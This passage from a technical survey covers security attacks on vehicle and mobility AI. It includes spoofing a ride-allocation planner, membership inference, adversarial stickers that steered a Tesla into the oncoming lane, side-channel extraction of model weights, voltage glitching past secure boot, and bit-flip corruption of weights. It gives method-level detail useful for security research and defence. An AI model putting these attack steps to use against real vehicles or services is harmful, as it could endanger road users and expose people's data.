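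The researchers could use that account to look up customers in the United States, Canada and Japan by name, phone number or other details. With the consent of Curry's mother, they retrieved a year of her car's locations, accurate to about five metres. They could also start, stop, lock and unlock a car remotely. When they tested the unlocking on a friend's car, she received no warning. Subaru fixed the flaw within a day of their report in November 2024.

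Cariad's exposed storage let outsiders read data, but a single login to Subaru's website gave access to both data and control functions. A thief could have used the location history to choose a time when the owner was away, and then opened the car. The researchers reported no access to the steering, brakes or driver-assistance software, so the flaw was much less dangerous to a moving car than the one in the Jeep.

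Subaru had given its employees a tool that could send commands to almost any customer's car and show a year of its locations. A call centre can use such a tool to help drivers who have locked themselves out, but it rarely needs a year of locations to do so. The company could also have required owners to approve each request on their phones.

### From stolen data to a further attack

*Information Security Analysis in the Passenger-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction* (2021) describes how stolen data might enable further attacks on a robotaxi service. An attacker reads data stored on a passenger's phone or in transit, and uses any credentials in it to pose as that passenger. An attacker who can also alter the service's logs may influence later rides, if the service plans them from past data.

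An attacker with stolen parameters or training recordings could prepare an attack on a model without sending it thousands of suspicious queries. A stolen key to training data storage might let an intruder add false examples, if the key permits writing as well as reading.

No publicly reported breach at a carmaker or mobility service appears to have led to an attack on a transport model. In the cases above, the Uber intruders wanted money, and the others who took data wanted a commercial advantage, public attention to a problem or proof of a security flaw. Criminals can sell personal data or hold it for ransom without learning anything about perception models, which probably explains much of the apparent lack of such attacks.

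The count could also miss some cases. A car that brakes for an adversarial pattern looks much like one that has made an ordinary mistake, and a company might never connect the incident with files stolen two years earlier. Still, it is plausible that attackers could use data stolen in a breach to attack a model, but there is no known example.

### Passenger spoofing

Attackers with stolen accounts can influence the models that mobility services use to allocate vehicles more easily than the models in cars, because the allocation models take customers' data as input. *A Survey of AI-Related Cyber Security Risks and Countermeasures in Mobility-as-a-Service* (Chu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes passenger spoofing, an attack on a planner trained by reinforcement learning. The planner assigns transport to passengers who book through a single app.

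The planner is designed to keep passengers satisfied over the long term, since satisfied passengers come back and bring in more profit. It therefore uses each passenger's profile and satisfaction with earlier trips, as well as traffic. Passengers supply some of this information and can falsify it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that two people request the same trip and only one car is free. The planner estimates what it stands to lose by making each of them wait:

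**expected loss = chance that the passenger stops using the service × future profit from that passenger**

| Passenger | Chance of leaving if made to wait | Future profit | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10% | $200 | $20 |
| Dishonest, true profile | 10% | $200 | $20 |
| Dishonest, false profile | 30% | $200 | $60 |

With true profiles, the two passengers are equal. After the dishonest passenger reports several bad experiences, the planner calculates correctly from false information and gives her the car, while the honest passenger waits. If she is attacking the service and never meant to be a customer, the service has risked $20 of real profit to protect $60 that does not exist.

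In the published attack, a dishonest passenger requests the same origin and destination as a regular one, and a second model, a reinforcement-learning agent, generates a false profile and satisfaction score for her. The agent receives a reward when the planner gives her priority, so it gradually learns which claims work. It does not need the planner's parameters if it can observe enough decisions.

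Chu and colleagues report that the attack grows stronger when several dishonest passengers cooperate, as agents that learn together and take account of where the attackers and honest passengers are. Five attackers in different districts can each delay someone, but if all five compete for the same car, four of them achieve nothing. Chu and Guo published the single-agent version in 2023 and the cooperative one in 2024. *Provably Stable Multi-Agent Routing with Bounded-Delay Adversaries in the Decision Loop* (2025) cites both, along with an attack that delays the charging of shared electric vehicles.

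The survey reports lower profit and satisfaction for the service and warns that regular passengers may face longer and more expensive trips, but it gives no figures for these effects. The damage to a real service would depend on how many vehicles are free. One false priority can mean a long wait for an honest passenger during a rail strike, but on a quiet night that passenger gets the next car.

A breach could make the attack quicker. An attacker with new accounts has to make many bookings to learn which profiles the planner prioritizes, and a service may distrust accounts with no history. Stolen customer records could show which profiles received priority, and stolen accounts would come with years of genuine trips. This is an inference from how the attack works, since the agent in the published design invents its profiles instead of using stolen ones.

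Dishonest drivers or vehicles can also exploit the same planner by reporting false positions close to waiting passengers to attract trips that they then fail to carry out. A service can check a claimed position against road sensors or a passenger's phone, but it has no independent measure of how dissatisfied a passenger is. It could give less weight to what passengers report and more to what they do, such as cancelling trips. Chu and colleagues say research on defences is still at an early stage. They suggest training the planner on adversarial examples but warn of an arms race with attackers who add more accounts.

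### Membership inference

A model can leak data about people even if nobody breaches the servers. In membership inference, the attacker has someone's record and tries to find out whether it was in the model's training data. The attack works because models often fit their training examples more closely than new ones. A model that predicts destinations might give 97% confidence to the right answer for a trip it was trained on, but only 60% for a similar trip that wasn't in its training data.

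The attacker trains a separate classifier to tell from the target model's outputs whether a record was in that model's training data. Chu and colleagues cite the first such attack, by Shokri and others, which was right more than 90% of the time for a model on Google's prediction service and more than 70% for one on Amazon's. Guessing would be right 50% of the time if half of the tested records were in the training data.

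The risk remains in federated learning, even though participants keep their raw data. In experiments by Nasr and others, also cited in the survey, a dishonest participant reached 76.7% accuracy and a dishonest central server reached 82.1%. The server may do better because it receives each participant's update separately. A later attack infers which participant held a record. If the participants are transport operators, that would reveal which company a person travelled with.

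Accuracy figures can make the attack seem more useful than it is. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 people, 100 of whom were in the training data, with a method that is right 77% of the time for both members and non-members. It flags 77 members and 2,277 non-members, so only about 3% of the people flagged were in the training data. The attack is more threatening when the attacker already suspects that a particular person was in the data.

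Membership in a model's training data can reveal more or less about a person, depending on the data. Learning that a commuter's trips helped train a citywide traffic model is of little use to an attacker, since almost everyone's trips may have been included. If an operator trained the model on journeys to dialysis appointments, however, membership reveals a medical condition. To recover the journey itself, an attacker needs a method such as the one in *Secrets Everywhere*, which completes a partly known trajectory.

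### Model inversion

Model inversion tries to reconstruct what the training data looked like. The attacker chooses an answer y and searches for the input that the model associates with it most strongly:

**reconstructed input = the x with the highest score f_y(x)**

Here f_y(x) is the model's score for answer y when the input is x. An attacker who has the model's parameters can do this in much the same way as she would compute an adversarial example, except that she starts from a blank image and can change it by any amount.

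Model inversion shows what a model has learned about a whole class, so it exposes a person only if the class corresponds to that person. Inverting a detector's "cyclist" class would at best produce a blurred, typical cyclist. A camera inside the car that recognises each registered driver is more vulnerable, because each class is one driver's face. Carmakers can reduce this risk by keeping the model in the car and returning only the driver's settings, without any scores.

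### Encryption and access control

Encryption protects data stolen from a disk or intercepted on a network, as long as the key is kept elsewhere. But as d'Aliberti and colleagues explain, a program or person normally has to decrypt data to use it. Training a model and labelling a cyclist in a video both require readable recordings. Cariad's exposed application illustrates the risk, because its working memory held usable keys.

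Some techniques protect data while it is in use. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that even the server's owner cannot look into, which suits a carmaker that trains its models on rented computers. Fully homomorphic encryption goes further by calculating on data without ever decrypting it, but it is very slow. d'Aliberti and colleagues mention a US military research programme that aims to classify one small image this way in under 25 milliseconds. A car has to process much larger images from several cameras, many times a second, so the method better suits occasional queries to a server.

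Access control, which determines who can decrypt which data, works best when employees can reach only the data their jobs require. A service technician, for instance, would see the records of cars in the workshop but not a worldwide list of complaints. Developers of AI models are harder to restrict because they often need very large sets of recordings. d'Aliberti and colleagues identify this concentration of data as a particular risk with malicious insiders.

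For those employees, limits and alarms on bulk copying can help. If an engineer who normally opens 50 files a day suddenly downloads 14,000, someone should notice within hours rather than ten months. The alarm would also go off for legitimate copying of a whole project, so a manager must be able to approve these transfers quickly. An insider who copied 50 files every day for most of a year would not set it off.

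### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. Suppose D and D′ are two sets of training data that differ only in that person's records, and M is the training method, which includes some randomness. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

**Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ**

Here ε limits how much the person's records can change the probability of any result, and δ is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails. Both symbols have different meanings for adversarial examples. The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. If ε is small, someone who studies the finished model can learn little about whether the person's data was used.

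The limit translates into a maximum success rate for membership inference. If δ is zero and the attacker starts with a 50% suspicion that someone was in the data, the model can raise it at most to these values:

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |

A company that announces "differential privacy" has therefore said very little unless it also gives ε and says whether D and D′ differ by one trip or by one person. If a commuter makes 500 trips in a year and the method protects each trip with an ε of 0.01, the protection for all her trips together can weaken to an ε of 5.

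Engineers usually achieve the guarantee by changing how the model learns. In ordinary training, each example contributes a gradient, a list of the changes to the parameters that would reduce the error on that example. The private method, which Abadi and others introduced, works in three steps:

1. Shorten any gradient above a fixed length, so that no example has too much influence.
2. Add up the gradients and add random noise.
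3. Use the noisy total to update the parameters.

The noise hides individual contributions, while patterns shared by thousands of examples remain visible. More noise gives a smaller ε but usually a less accurate model. Accuracy is likely to drop most for rare cases, such as people in wheelchairs, because a few examples may not stand out from the noise. This may be acceptable in a traffic forecast, but a perception model that misses unusual road users is dangerous. Chu and colleagues list alternatives that aim for a better balance between privacy and accuracy. One of them, SELENA, trains several models on different parts of the data and then combines what they have learned. It gives no equivalent of the inequality above, so the evidence that it protects privacy comes from tests against known attacks.

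Training models with differential privacy does not protect the original records, so it would not have made Cariad's location data or the complaints held by Tesla any safer. It also does not keep passwords, source code or model parameters secret, prevent model extraction, or hide facts about groups. If a model learns that cars parked overnight at a certain site usually belong to police officers, anyone who sees a car there can infer that its owner is probably a police officer, even if the owner's data was not used in training.

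### Short retention and blurring

Data minimisation means collecting less data, storing it less precisely and deleting it sooner. It is the only one of these defences that still works after an intruder has obtained every password, because the intruder cannot copy data that has been deleted. If a service records 100,000 rides a day, an intruder who copies everything gets 3 million rides if the service deletes records after 30 days, and 36.5 million if it deletes them after a year.

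A burglary in San Francisco in January 2026 illustrates a drawback of limiting the data that robotaxi companies keep. A thief took clothing from a yoga studio and left in a Waymo robotaxi. The car model has 29 cameras and every ride is linked to an account, so the detective expected an easier case than usual. Jacobs, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, reports in *A thief used a Waymo as a getaway car* that Waymo no longer had the video from inside the car when the police filed a warrant in April. It still had the video from outside, but with the faces blurred. The account didn't lead the police to the thief either, and they had made no arrest nearly six months after the burglary.

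Waymo has not disclosed how long it keeps video, so it is unclear whether a faster warrant would have succeeded. Police in many places can ask a company to preserve specific records while they apply for a warrant. If they ask before the deletion date, this would save the evidence in one case without extending storage for every passenger.

The measures that frustrated the detective would also have hindered a data thief. Someone who stole the outside footage in April could not have recognised passers-by from their blurred faces, and the records of passengers' conversations and behaviour in January had been deleted. But blurring removes less information than deletion. The footage still shows clothing, the time and the street, which may be enough for someone who knows the person to identify them.

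Engineers also lose useful data when a company removes faces or deletes footage. A pedestrian's face shows whether she has noticed the car, which may help a model predict whether she will step into the road. Footage of a near miss may matter only months later, when a second one reveals a pattern. A company can keep short clips of such events and delete the uneventful hours around them, but the remaining footage then mostly shows situations that were difficult for its cars, which is also the footage an attacker would most want.

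## 2019 to the present: reading the model out of the driving computer

Carmakers can limit what an intruder finds on their servers, but they have to put a working copy of the driving model in every car they sell. Anyone who buys the car, or a used driving computer from a scrapyard, gets a copy. The new owner can run the model on chosen inputs without query limits, record what the hardware does while it runs, or try to read the stored files.

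### Tencent's study of a Tesla (2019)

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), from the Chinese company Tencent's Keen Security Lab, shows how much an attacker can gain from access to the computer, even without the model's parameters. The team used a software flaw, since fixed, to gain root access (full control of the operating system) on a Model S with Tesla's hardware 2.5, without having to tamper with a chip.

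Tesla had not encrypted the computer's software, so the team could study how the programs worked together. One large neural network handled most of the perception, including tracking cars and finding lanes. The team could not read the network because Tesla had compiled parts of it in a private format, but they could replace a camera image just before it entered the network and then read the network's output.

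The researchers began with the automatic wipers. A camera films the windscreen, and a small network scores how likely the glass is to be wet, from 0 to 1. They looked for an adversarial example that would raise this score on a dry windscreen. Training a surrogate model took too long because each trial on the car needed at least a second. Even so, 10,000 trials would take about three hours, compared with a week if they staged scenes in front of the cameras.

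The researchers chose a search method that needs no knowledge of the network. It starts with 50 random disturbances to the image, scores each one on the car, and moves each towards the best results so far. After several rounds, the score had risen from 0.01 to 0.82 and the wipers started, although the altered image looked almost the same as the original.

An attacker cannot alter every pixel of a real scene, so the team next put a television in front of the car and used a search algorithm to adjust the picture according to the car's response. Random black and white dots had little effect, but a texture that resembled water or stone turned the wipers on.

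In the tests on lane markings, patches on the road could hide a lane line from the car, but only if they were so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. The team concluded that Tesla's lane recognition was robust, and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly covered lines. A network that is good at finding worn lines might also find lines that do not exist, so the team put a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection. With automatic steering on, the car treated the stickers as a continuation of its lane and drove into the oncoming lane.

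The wiper and lane attacks do not require access to the victim's car. The team needed root access to its own car to study the system and to quickly try out images in the digital tests.

Root access also let the researchers steer the car with a wireless gamepad. The steering messages contained a counter and a checksum, so simply injecting forged messages did not work. The team instead changed the steering angle inside Tesla's own program, which then sent it with a correct counter and checksum. Message authentication would not have stopped this attack. With cruise control on, the gamepad worked even at high speed.

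Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's replies with its summary of the study. Tesla said it had fixed the main flaw behind the steering attack in 2017 and released a further update in 2018, both before it received the report. It also said it had never seen a customer affected. It dismissed the other two tests as unrealistic, because drivers do not encounter televisions directly in front of the windscreen and can override the steering at any time. In a reply quoted in InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*, the company ruled out a bug bounty payment but praised the team's effort and skill. Elon Musk called the research "solid work", the South China Morning Post reported.

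Tesla's objection to the television is fair, and wipers that run unnecessarily do little harm. Its argument that the driver can take over is weaker for the stickers. An attentive driver might correct the steering in time, but would have only moments to do so with traffic approaching, and a robotaxi has no driver.

### What timing and emissions reveal about a network

The team had root access but could not read the network's parameters. An attacker may be able to infer them through a side channel, because the signals a computer leaks depend on what it is calculating.

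Timing reveals the least about a network. One with more layers generally takes longer to run, and *Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) cites work that used this to estimate a network's depth.

Emissions reveal more about the network's structure. Each type of layer puts a different load on the processor, so the current through the chip and the magnetic field around it change from layer to layer. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) reports a strong correlation between this field and the steps of the network. It describes rebuilding networks from the signal and using the copies to prepare adversarial examples for the originals. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024), Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues measured the emissions of a Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer for devices such as cameras and robots, and could easily tell 15 popular network designs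 apart.

An attacker cannot run the model from its design alone, but she can use the design to choose what kind of surrogate to train. The methods that recover individual weights also usually require knowing the design.

### Recording the traffic between chips (2020)

In many computers, the main processor sends a model's weights to a separate graphics processor (GPU) over an internal connection called PCIe. Zhu and colleagues found that this traffic was unencrypted and that someone with physical access could record it with a commercial analyser.

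They first ran their own models and noted which commands on the connection corresponded to which type of layer. They then ran the target model on a single image, recorded the traffic, and used their notes to interpret it. Only 1% to 2% of the millions of recorded packets were useful.

The method rebuilt all three test models on each of three desktop GPUs in 5 to 17 minutes. The largest model had about 15 million parameters. Each copy matched its original's accuracy exactly on 10,000 test images, and the researchers report that the parameters were identical, so the copies should also repeat the originals' mistakes. Attacks that use only a model's answers have needed far more work to copy much smaller networks.

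The team attacked public models that classify small images. A larger model of about 500 megabytes produced slightly more traffic than the team's recorder could store, though bigger recorders were available. The attacker must also be able to attach the recorder to a connection between chips. If the GPU is on the same chip as the main processor, as in many embedded computers, the weights do not cross PCIe. Encrypting the traffic would prevent the attack, but Zhu and colleagues noted that ordinary GPUs of the time could not decrypt it.

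### Recovering individual weights from emissions (2023)

An attacker without access to such a connection can try to work out the weights from the chip's emissions. The method relies on how a network computes. A layer multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the products in steps:

**new sum = old sum + weight × input**

The chip stores each sum in binary, and its emissions vary slightly with the number of ones. An attacker who knows the inputs can therefore predict the number of ones for each possible weight and see which prediction best fits the measurements.

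Suppose, as an invented example, that the old sum is zero and the attacker measures the emissions for four inputs:

| Input | Measured signal | Ones if the weight is 3 | Ones if the weight is 5 | Ones if the weight is 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 3.0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Correlation with the signal | | 0.996 | −0.078 | 0.350 |

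The weight is almost certainly 3. The attacker can use it to calculate the sum at this step, then move on to the next weight.

On a real GPU, many other calculations run at the same time and almost drown out the signal, so the attacker has to repeat the measurement many times. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) attacked a version of EfficientNet, a widely used image network, on two Jetson computers. On the Jetson Nano, they recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers. Recording took ten days, and each weight then took about six minutes to calculate. On the newer Jetson Orin Nano, they recorded for one day and recovered 316 parameters from the first layer.

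The whole network has millions of parameters. At six minutes each, a million weights would take one computer more than 11 years, though an attacker could divide the work among many computers. Later layers were also harder to extract on the Orin Nano, because the chip adds four products in one step. The attacker then has to guess four weights together, from about 4.3 billion combinations instead of 256. The researchers judged that extracting a full model was beyond their own resources but not those of a state or a well-funded company.

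They also assumed that the attacker knew the network's design and had an identical computer to practise on. Both assumptions are realistic for someone who can buy two of the same car. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that even closed, commercial GPU software is vulnerable to this kind of attack.

Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access. Carmakers would struggle to follow that advice because the person most likely to open the computer may be its owner.

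### Faster and more distant measurements (2026)

In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) attacked the Orin Nano again, this time while it used Tensor Cores, the specialised units that perform most of the calculations in large networks on recent Nvidia chips. Earlier attacks had modelled one small stream of calculations and treated the rest as noise. The new method predicts the combined emissions of many parallel calculations that use the same weight.

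It recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. The paper gives averages of both 100,000 and 300,000 recordings per weight and compares them with the millions needed in 2023, but that earlier figure applied mainly to the older Jetson Nano. On the Orin Nano, the 2023 attack needed 300,000 on average, so the gain on that computer may be small, although the new target was harder. A further refinement, which combined several moments in each recording, found one weight after just over 10,000 recordings.

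The researchers also measured a desktop GPU running a small language model, using an antenna instead of a probe on the chip. They detected signals that depended on the model's weights, and could still measure the GPU's emissions through glass from 100 centimetres away. They describe this part of the work as exploratory. It suggests that an attacker might one day learn something about a model without opening the computer, but a car's driving computer sits behind metal and near many other electronics.

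| Experiment | Device | Target | Parameters recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, 2020 | Three desktop GPUs | Three image classifiers | All (up to 15 million) |
| Horvath and colleagues, 2023 | Jetson Nano | EfficientNet | 9,564, from two layers |
| Horvath and colleagues, 2023 | Jetson Orin Nano | EfficientNet | 316, from one layer |
| Horvath and colleagues, 2026 | Jetson Orin Nano | Two-layer network | 288, from one layer |

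None of these experiments used a car's driving computer. According to the 2026 paper, however, an attacker may not need to measure every weight. Developers often adapt a public model by training a small set of additional weights. If a carmaker did this, the attacker could download the public model and would have to measure only the added weights.

### Secure boot and why one check matters

Measuring a model's weights one by one is slow, but an attacker who can run her own programs on the driving computer may be able to read the weights directly. Secure boot is meant to stop her from running such programs. When the computer starts, each program uses the maker's public key to check the next one's signature before starting it.

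The chain begins with a short program that the manufacturer builds permanently into the chip. This program checks the first loader, which checks the next one, and so on until the operating system and the driving software are running. An attacker who changes a stored program cannot produce a valid signature for the new version.

Each check protects only the step that follows it. If the chip skips the first check and starts the attacker's loader, that loader decides whether to check the operating system, and the attacker can leave that check out. Later signatures then give no protection, even if they are mathematically sound, because no trustworthy program remains to verify them.

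The result of a signature check may depend on one instruction, such as "if the signature is wrong, stop". In voltage glitching, the attacker tries to disrupt that instruction by lowering the chip's supply voltage for a few millionths of a second while the check is running. Usually nothing happens or the chip crashes. Occasionally the chip skips the instruction or computes it wrongly, and carries on as if the signature had been correct. Because a computer can restart the chip and repeat the attempt automatically, even a low success rate may be enough.

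Smartcard makers began to defend against such faults around 2000. The car industry had reason to worry by 2018, when researchers from the security firm Riscure and VU University Amsterdam used glitches to extract software from protected ECUs.

### Nvidia's Tegra X2 (2021)

In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021), Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues tested the Tegra X2, an Nvidia chip that Tesla used in its Autopilot computers and Mercedes-Benz used in its entertainment systems. The researchers, most of them at the Technical University of Berlin, used an Nvidia developer module instead of a computer from a car.

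They found a hidden loader that Nvidia used for testing. It accepted any program without a signature and ran it with the highest privileges. In chips for sale, Nvidia had disabled the loader by setting fuses, which are tiny switches that can be set only once. But the chip still had to check the fuses each time it started, and a glitch during that check made it open the loader anyway.

Finding the right moment took about eight hours. After that, the attack usually worked within two seconds. It let the team read the chip's permanent start-up program and the keys that decrypt the next one. An earlier leak of source code for the start-up program of related Nvidia chips helped the team carry out the attack. They write that this code greatly increased their understanding.

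An attacker could also hide a small circuit in the computer to repeat the glitch at every start, so that the car would always run the attacker's software. Bittner and colleagues warn that such software could change how a car reacts to people in its path, but they did not build or test any.

Nvidia reproduced the attack and said all its newer Tegra chips contained countermeasures. It could not easily repair the chips already in use, because the flaw is in a program permanently built into them.

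### Tesla's own chips (2023 onwards)

In 2019 Tesla replaced Nvidia's chip with its own in a driving computer it calls hardware 3. *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), the Chaos Computer Club's announcement of a talk given that December, describes how researchers used a voltage glitch to gain root access to this computer. They could extract its code and its users' data, and they also obtained the unique key it uses to prove its identity to Tesla's servers.

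The same researchers had earlier attacked Tesla's entertainment system, where they could temporarily switch on features that owners normally pay for.

Tesla introduced hardware 4 in 2023. Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues report in *Glitching AP4* that mostly the same attack worked on it, although they had to remove more components from the board. They found no new protection against glitches. A talk given the same year almost certainly came too late to influence the design, but the work on the Tegra X2 had already shown the risk.

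The chip in hardware 4 stores a short fingerprint of Tesla's root certificate, on which all the later signatures depend. At start-up, the chip compares this fingerprint with the certificate in the computer's memory. The researchers substituted their own certificate and used a glitch to get past the comparison. The later checks then ran normally and accepted the researchers' programs, because the programs' signatures matched the substituted certificate.

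The team succeeded in 292 of 60,083 attempts, or about one in 206. It made 33 attempts a second, so it succeeded roughly every six seconds and finished the test in half an hour. The figures come from a single chip, and others may be easier or harder to attack. At the same speed, an attack on a chip a hundred times more resistant would still succeed about every ten minutes.

### Making a check harder to skip

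Bittner and colleagues recommend combining several defences. Resin and metal covers make it harder to reach the power supply, but the owner of a car has time to remove them. A sensor inside the chip can detect a sudden drop in voltage and shut the chip down, though it may miss some subtle glitches. Attackers can also cause faults with electromagnetic pulses, which may not cause a detectable drop in voltage.

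Software can repeat an important check, so that one skipped instruction is no longer enough. If the chance of skipping each check is p and the checks fail independently, the attacker has to succeed n times in a row:

**chance of skipping all checks = pⁿ**

With the rates measured on hardware 4, the average time to a success would grow as follows:

| Number of checks | Attempts needed on average | Time at 33 attempts a second |
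|---|---|---|
| 1 | 206 | 6 seconds |
| 2 | 42,000 | 21 minutes |
| 3 | 8.7 million | 3 days |

This calculation favors the defender, because one longer disturbance might affect all the checks if they are close together. Designers therefore try to vary the checks' timing and form. Three days is also a short time for someone who owns the computer. Repeated checks would do more against a hidden circuit that has to succeed every time the car starts, because a driver would notice if the car took 21 minutes to become ready.

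### Tesla's encrypted weights

Tesla does not rely on secure boot alone to protect its models. In hardware 4 it also encrypts the weights, so that someone with root access to the main operating system cannot simply copy them. Kühnapfel and colleagues describe how this works:

1. The driving computer downloads the encrypted weights from Tesla's servers and asks for the key that decrypts them.
2. Tesla encrypts this key for that particular computer and signs the message.
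3. A small processor inside the chip verifies Tesla's signature and decrypts the key. The chip then encrypts the key again with one of its own keys and stores it.
4. When the car needs the model, the chip loads the encrypted weights into secure memory inside the accelerator, the part that runs the neural networks, and decrypts them there.

The decrypted weights never leave that memory. The main processors, which run the operating system, can make the accelerator run the model but cannot read the weights. Tencent's team controlled the operating system in 2019, but on hardware 4 that would not have been enough to obtain the weights.

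A glitch at start-up gets around this design because it gives the attacker control of the small processors too. The decrypted key to the weights has to pass through the memory of one of these processors, where the attacker's program can read it. Someone with this key and the encrypted weights should be able to decrypt them on any computer, without accessing the accelerator's secure memory. The model would then no longer be secret, even though Tesla's promise about the accelerator would still be true.

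Kühnapfel and colleagues list the key as extractable. They do not report that they decrypted any weights, so the step from the key to a readable model is likely but not demonstrated. Their assessment of the main keys is as follows:

| Key | Purpose | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Board key | Proves the computer's identity to Tesla's servers | Extractable |
| Weight encryption key | Decrypts the models | Extractable |
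| Flash memory key | Decrypts the computer's stored files | Uncertain |
| Chip's root keys | Protect the other keys | Seem safe |

The difference is largely due to where the chip keeps each key. The chip's encryption circuits can decrypt data for a program using a key stored in a key slot, but no program can read the key itself. The board key and the weight key, however, both appear in ordinary memory at some point. The researchers therefore advise designers to use key slots wherever possible.

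An attacker who controls the chip might still use it to decrypt data with a key in a slot, but only while she has that chip. If she copies the key, she can decrypt data elsewhere and share the key with others.

Neither of the extractable keys would let an attacker send false updates to other cars, because updates must be signed with Tesla's private key, which is not in the car. The board key could let an attacker impersonate one particular computer. The weights are a greater concern for the fleet, because one readable copy could be enough to study every car with the same software.

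That copy would give the attacker white-box access. She could compute adversarial examples on as many computers as she could afford, whereas Tencent's team had to wait at least a second for each trial on the car. She would still need the network's design and a way to run it outside Tesla's accelerator, and the resulting pattern would have to work on a real road.

Encryption also does not hide the calculations. The accelerator has to use the decrypted weights to recognise a pedestrian, and its emissions may depend on them, as a Jetson's do. None of the studies above tested this on Tesla's chip.

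### Secrecy and independent access

Carmakers have good reason to lock these computers, because secrecy protects an expensive model from competitors and limits attackers to slower, black-box methods. Locking also helps the owner, because a thief who steals the computer cannot easily read the camera recordings stored on it.

The researchers who bypassed Tesla's security argue that it also obstructs legitimate investigation. Chaos Computer Club said in its announcement that the security hinders outsiders from obtaining camera recordings and sensor data that could help explain crashes. Kühnapfel and colleagues add that access lets independent experts check how the system treats personal data, look for vulnerabilities such as adversarial examples, and investigate rumours of hidden features. They acknowledge that glitching threatens Tesla's intellectual property, but warn that the opportunity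 for outside analysis is disappearing as manufacturers improve their protection.

Some independent tests do not need access to the computer. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe how Euro NCAP, a European safety programme, buys cars on the open market and compares their performance in standard tests. Newer European rules go further by setting requirements for a wide range of driving conditions and letting regulators retest cars already in production.

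These tests show what a car does in the chosen situations, and carmakers know the standard procedures in advance. Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that a maker could tune a system to react to the standard dummies even if it still misses pedestrians who look different. An examiner with access to the model could search for such failures systematically.

A maker that allows access gives up only as much security as secrecy was providing. Tencent's team misled Tesla's lane recognition without knowing any of the model's weights, and a small group of researchers broke into three generations of chips used in Tesla's driving computers. Secrecy evidently does not stop a skilled and patient owner, though it probably stops many less capable attackers. The evidence cannot show how many, because failed attempts rarely become public.

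Some of the conflict comes from treating all the data in the computer alike. A crash investigator needs the recordings from one car but usually not the model's weights. Hardware 4 already protects stored files and weights with different keys, so a carmaker could give an investigator or the owner access to the recordings while keeping the model secret. The carmaker could similarly allow privacy checks by letting an examiner see what the car records and sends.

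Searching for adversarial examples is harder to do without access to the model, because a worst-case test needs the weights. A carmaker could let auditors examine the weights under a confidentiality agreement, on its own premises if necessary. Critics may object that the company would then choose its auditors and influence what they publish. A regulator could appoint the auditors instead, but it would have to protect the weights at least as well as the carmaker does.

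## 2019 to the present: corrupting a model in the computer's memory

When a driving computer starts, it copies the model's weights from storage into working memory and keeps them there while the car drives. An attacker who can change that copy can change what the model does without touching the stored file or its signature. Voltage glitching disturbs one calculation, but a bit flip (a stored 0 changed to 1, or a 1 to 0) alters a weight, which the model then uses for every camera image until the computer loads a fresh copy. Secure boot does not catch this because it checks programs as they start, before the flip happens.

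### What one flipped bit does to a weight

Many models store each weight as an 8-bit whole number to save memory and energy. Computers usually write these numbers in two's complement, in which the top bit counts as −128 and the others count as 64, 32, 16 and so on:

**value = −128·b7 + 64·b6 + 32·b5 + … + 2·b1 + b0**

The weight +5 is stored as 00000101, or 4 + 1. Flipping the lowest bit gives +4, which hardly matters, but flipping the top bit gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123, so a weight that slightly favoured an answer now counts heavily against it.

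The damage is still limited. The model multiplies each whole number by a scale that the layer shares. If the largest weight in the layer is 0.5, the scale is 0.5/127, and the flip changes the weight from about 0.02 to about −0.48. That is a big change, but other weights in the layer may already be that far from zero.

A 16-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, five exponent bits (E) and ten fraction bits (F):

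**value = ± 2^(E − 15) × (1 + F/1024)**

For 0.5, E is 14, or 01110 in binary, and F is 0. The top exponent bit is worth 16, so flipping it raises E to 30 and the weight to 2^15, or 32,768. The input this weight multiplies will now outweigh all the others. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes 0.5 only to about 0.5005.

### Searching for the most damaging bits (2019)

Rakin, He and Fan (2019) found in *Bit-Flip Attack* that flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly chosen floating-point weight could make ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, useless. The 8-bit version was much more resistant, losing less than one percentage point of accuracy after 100 random flips. To damage that version with few flips, an attacker has to choose which bits to flip.

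The researchers adapted the idea behind adversarial examples, but changed the weights instead of the image. The gradient of the loss describes how the model's error responds to a small change in each weight, which gives an estimate for any flip:

**estimated change in loss ≈ gradient × change in the weight**

Suppose a weight is +5 and the loss rises by 0.01 for each unit the weight falls. Flipping the top bit lowers the weight by 128, so the estimated rise in loss is 1.28. Flipping the lowest bit raises the loss by only 0.01. Flipping the second-highest bit raises the weight by 64 and should reduce the loss, so the attacker leaves it alone.

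The search repeats four steps:

1. Run a sample of images through the model and calculate the gradient for every bit.
2. In each layer, flip the highest-ranked bit, measure the actual loss and restore the bit.
3. Permanently flip the bit from the layer in which the loss rose most.
4. Start again with the damaged model.

The test in the second step is necessary because a gradient is accurate only for small changes, and a jump of 128 is large. Starting again matters because each flip changes the effect of the next.

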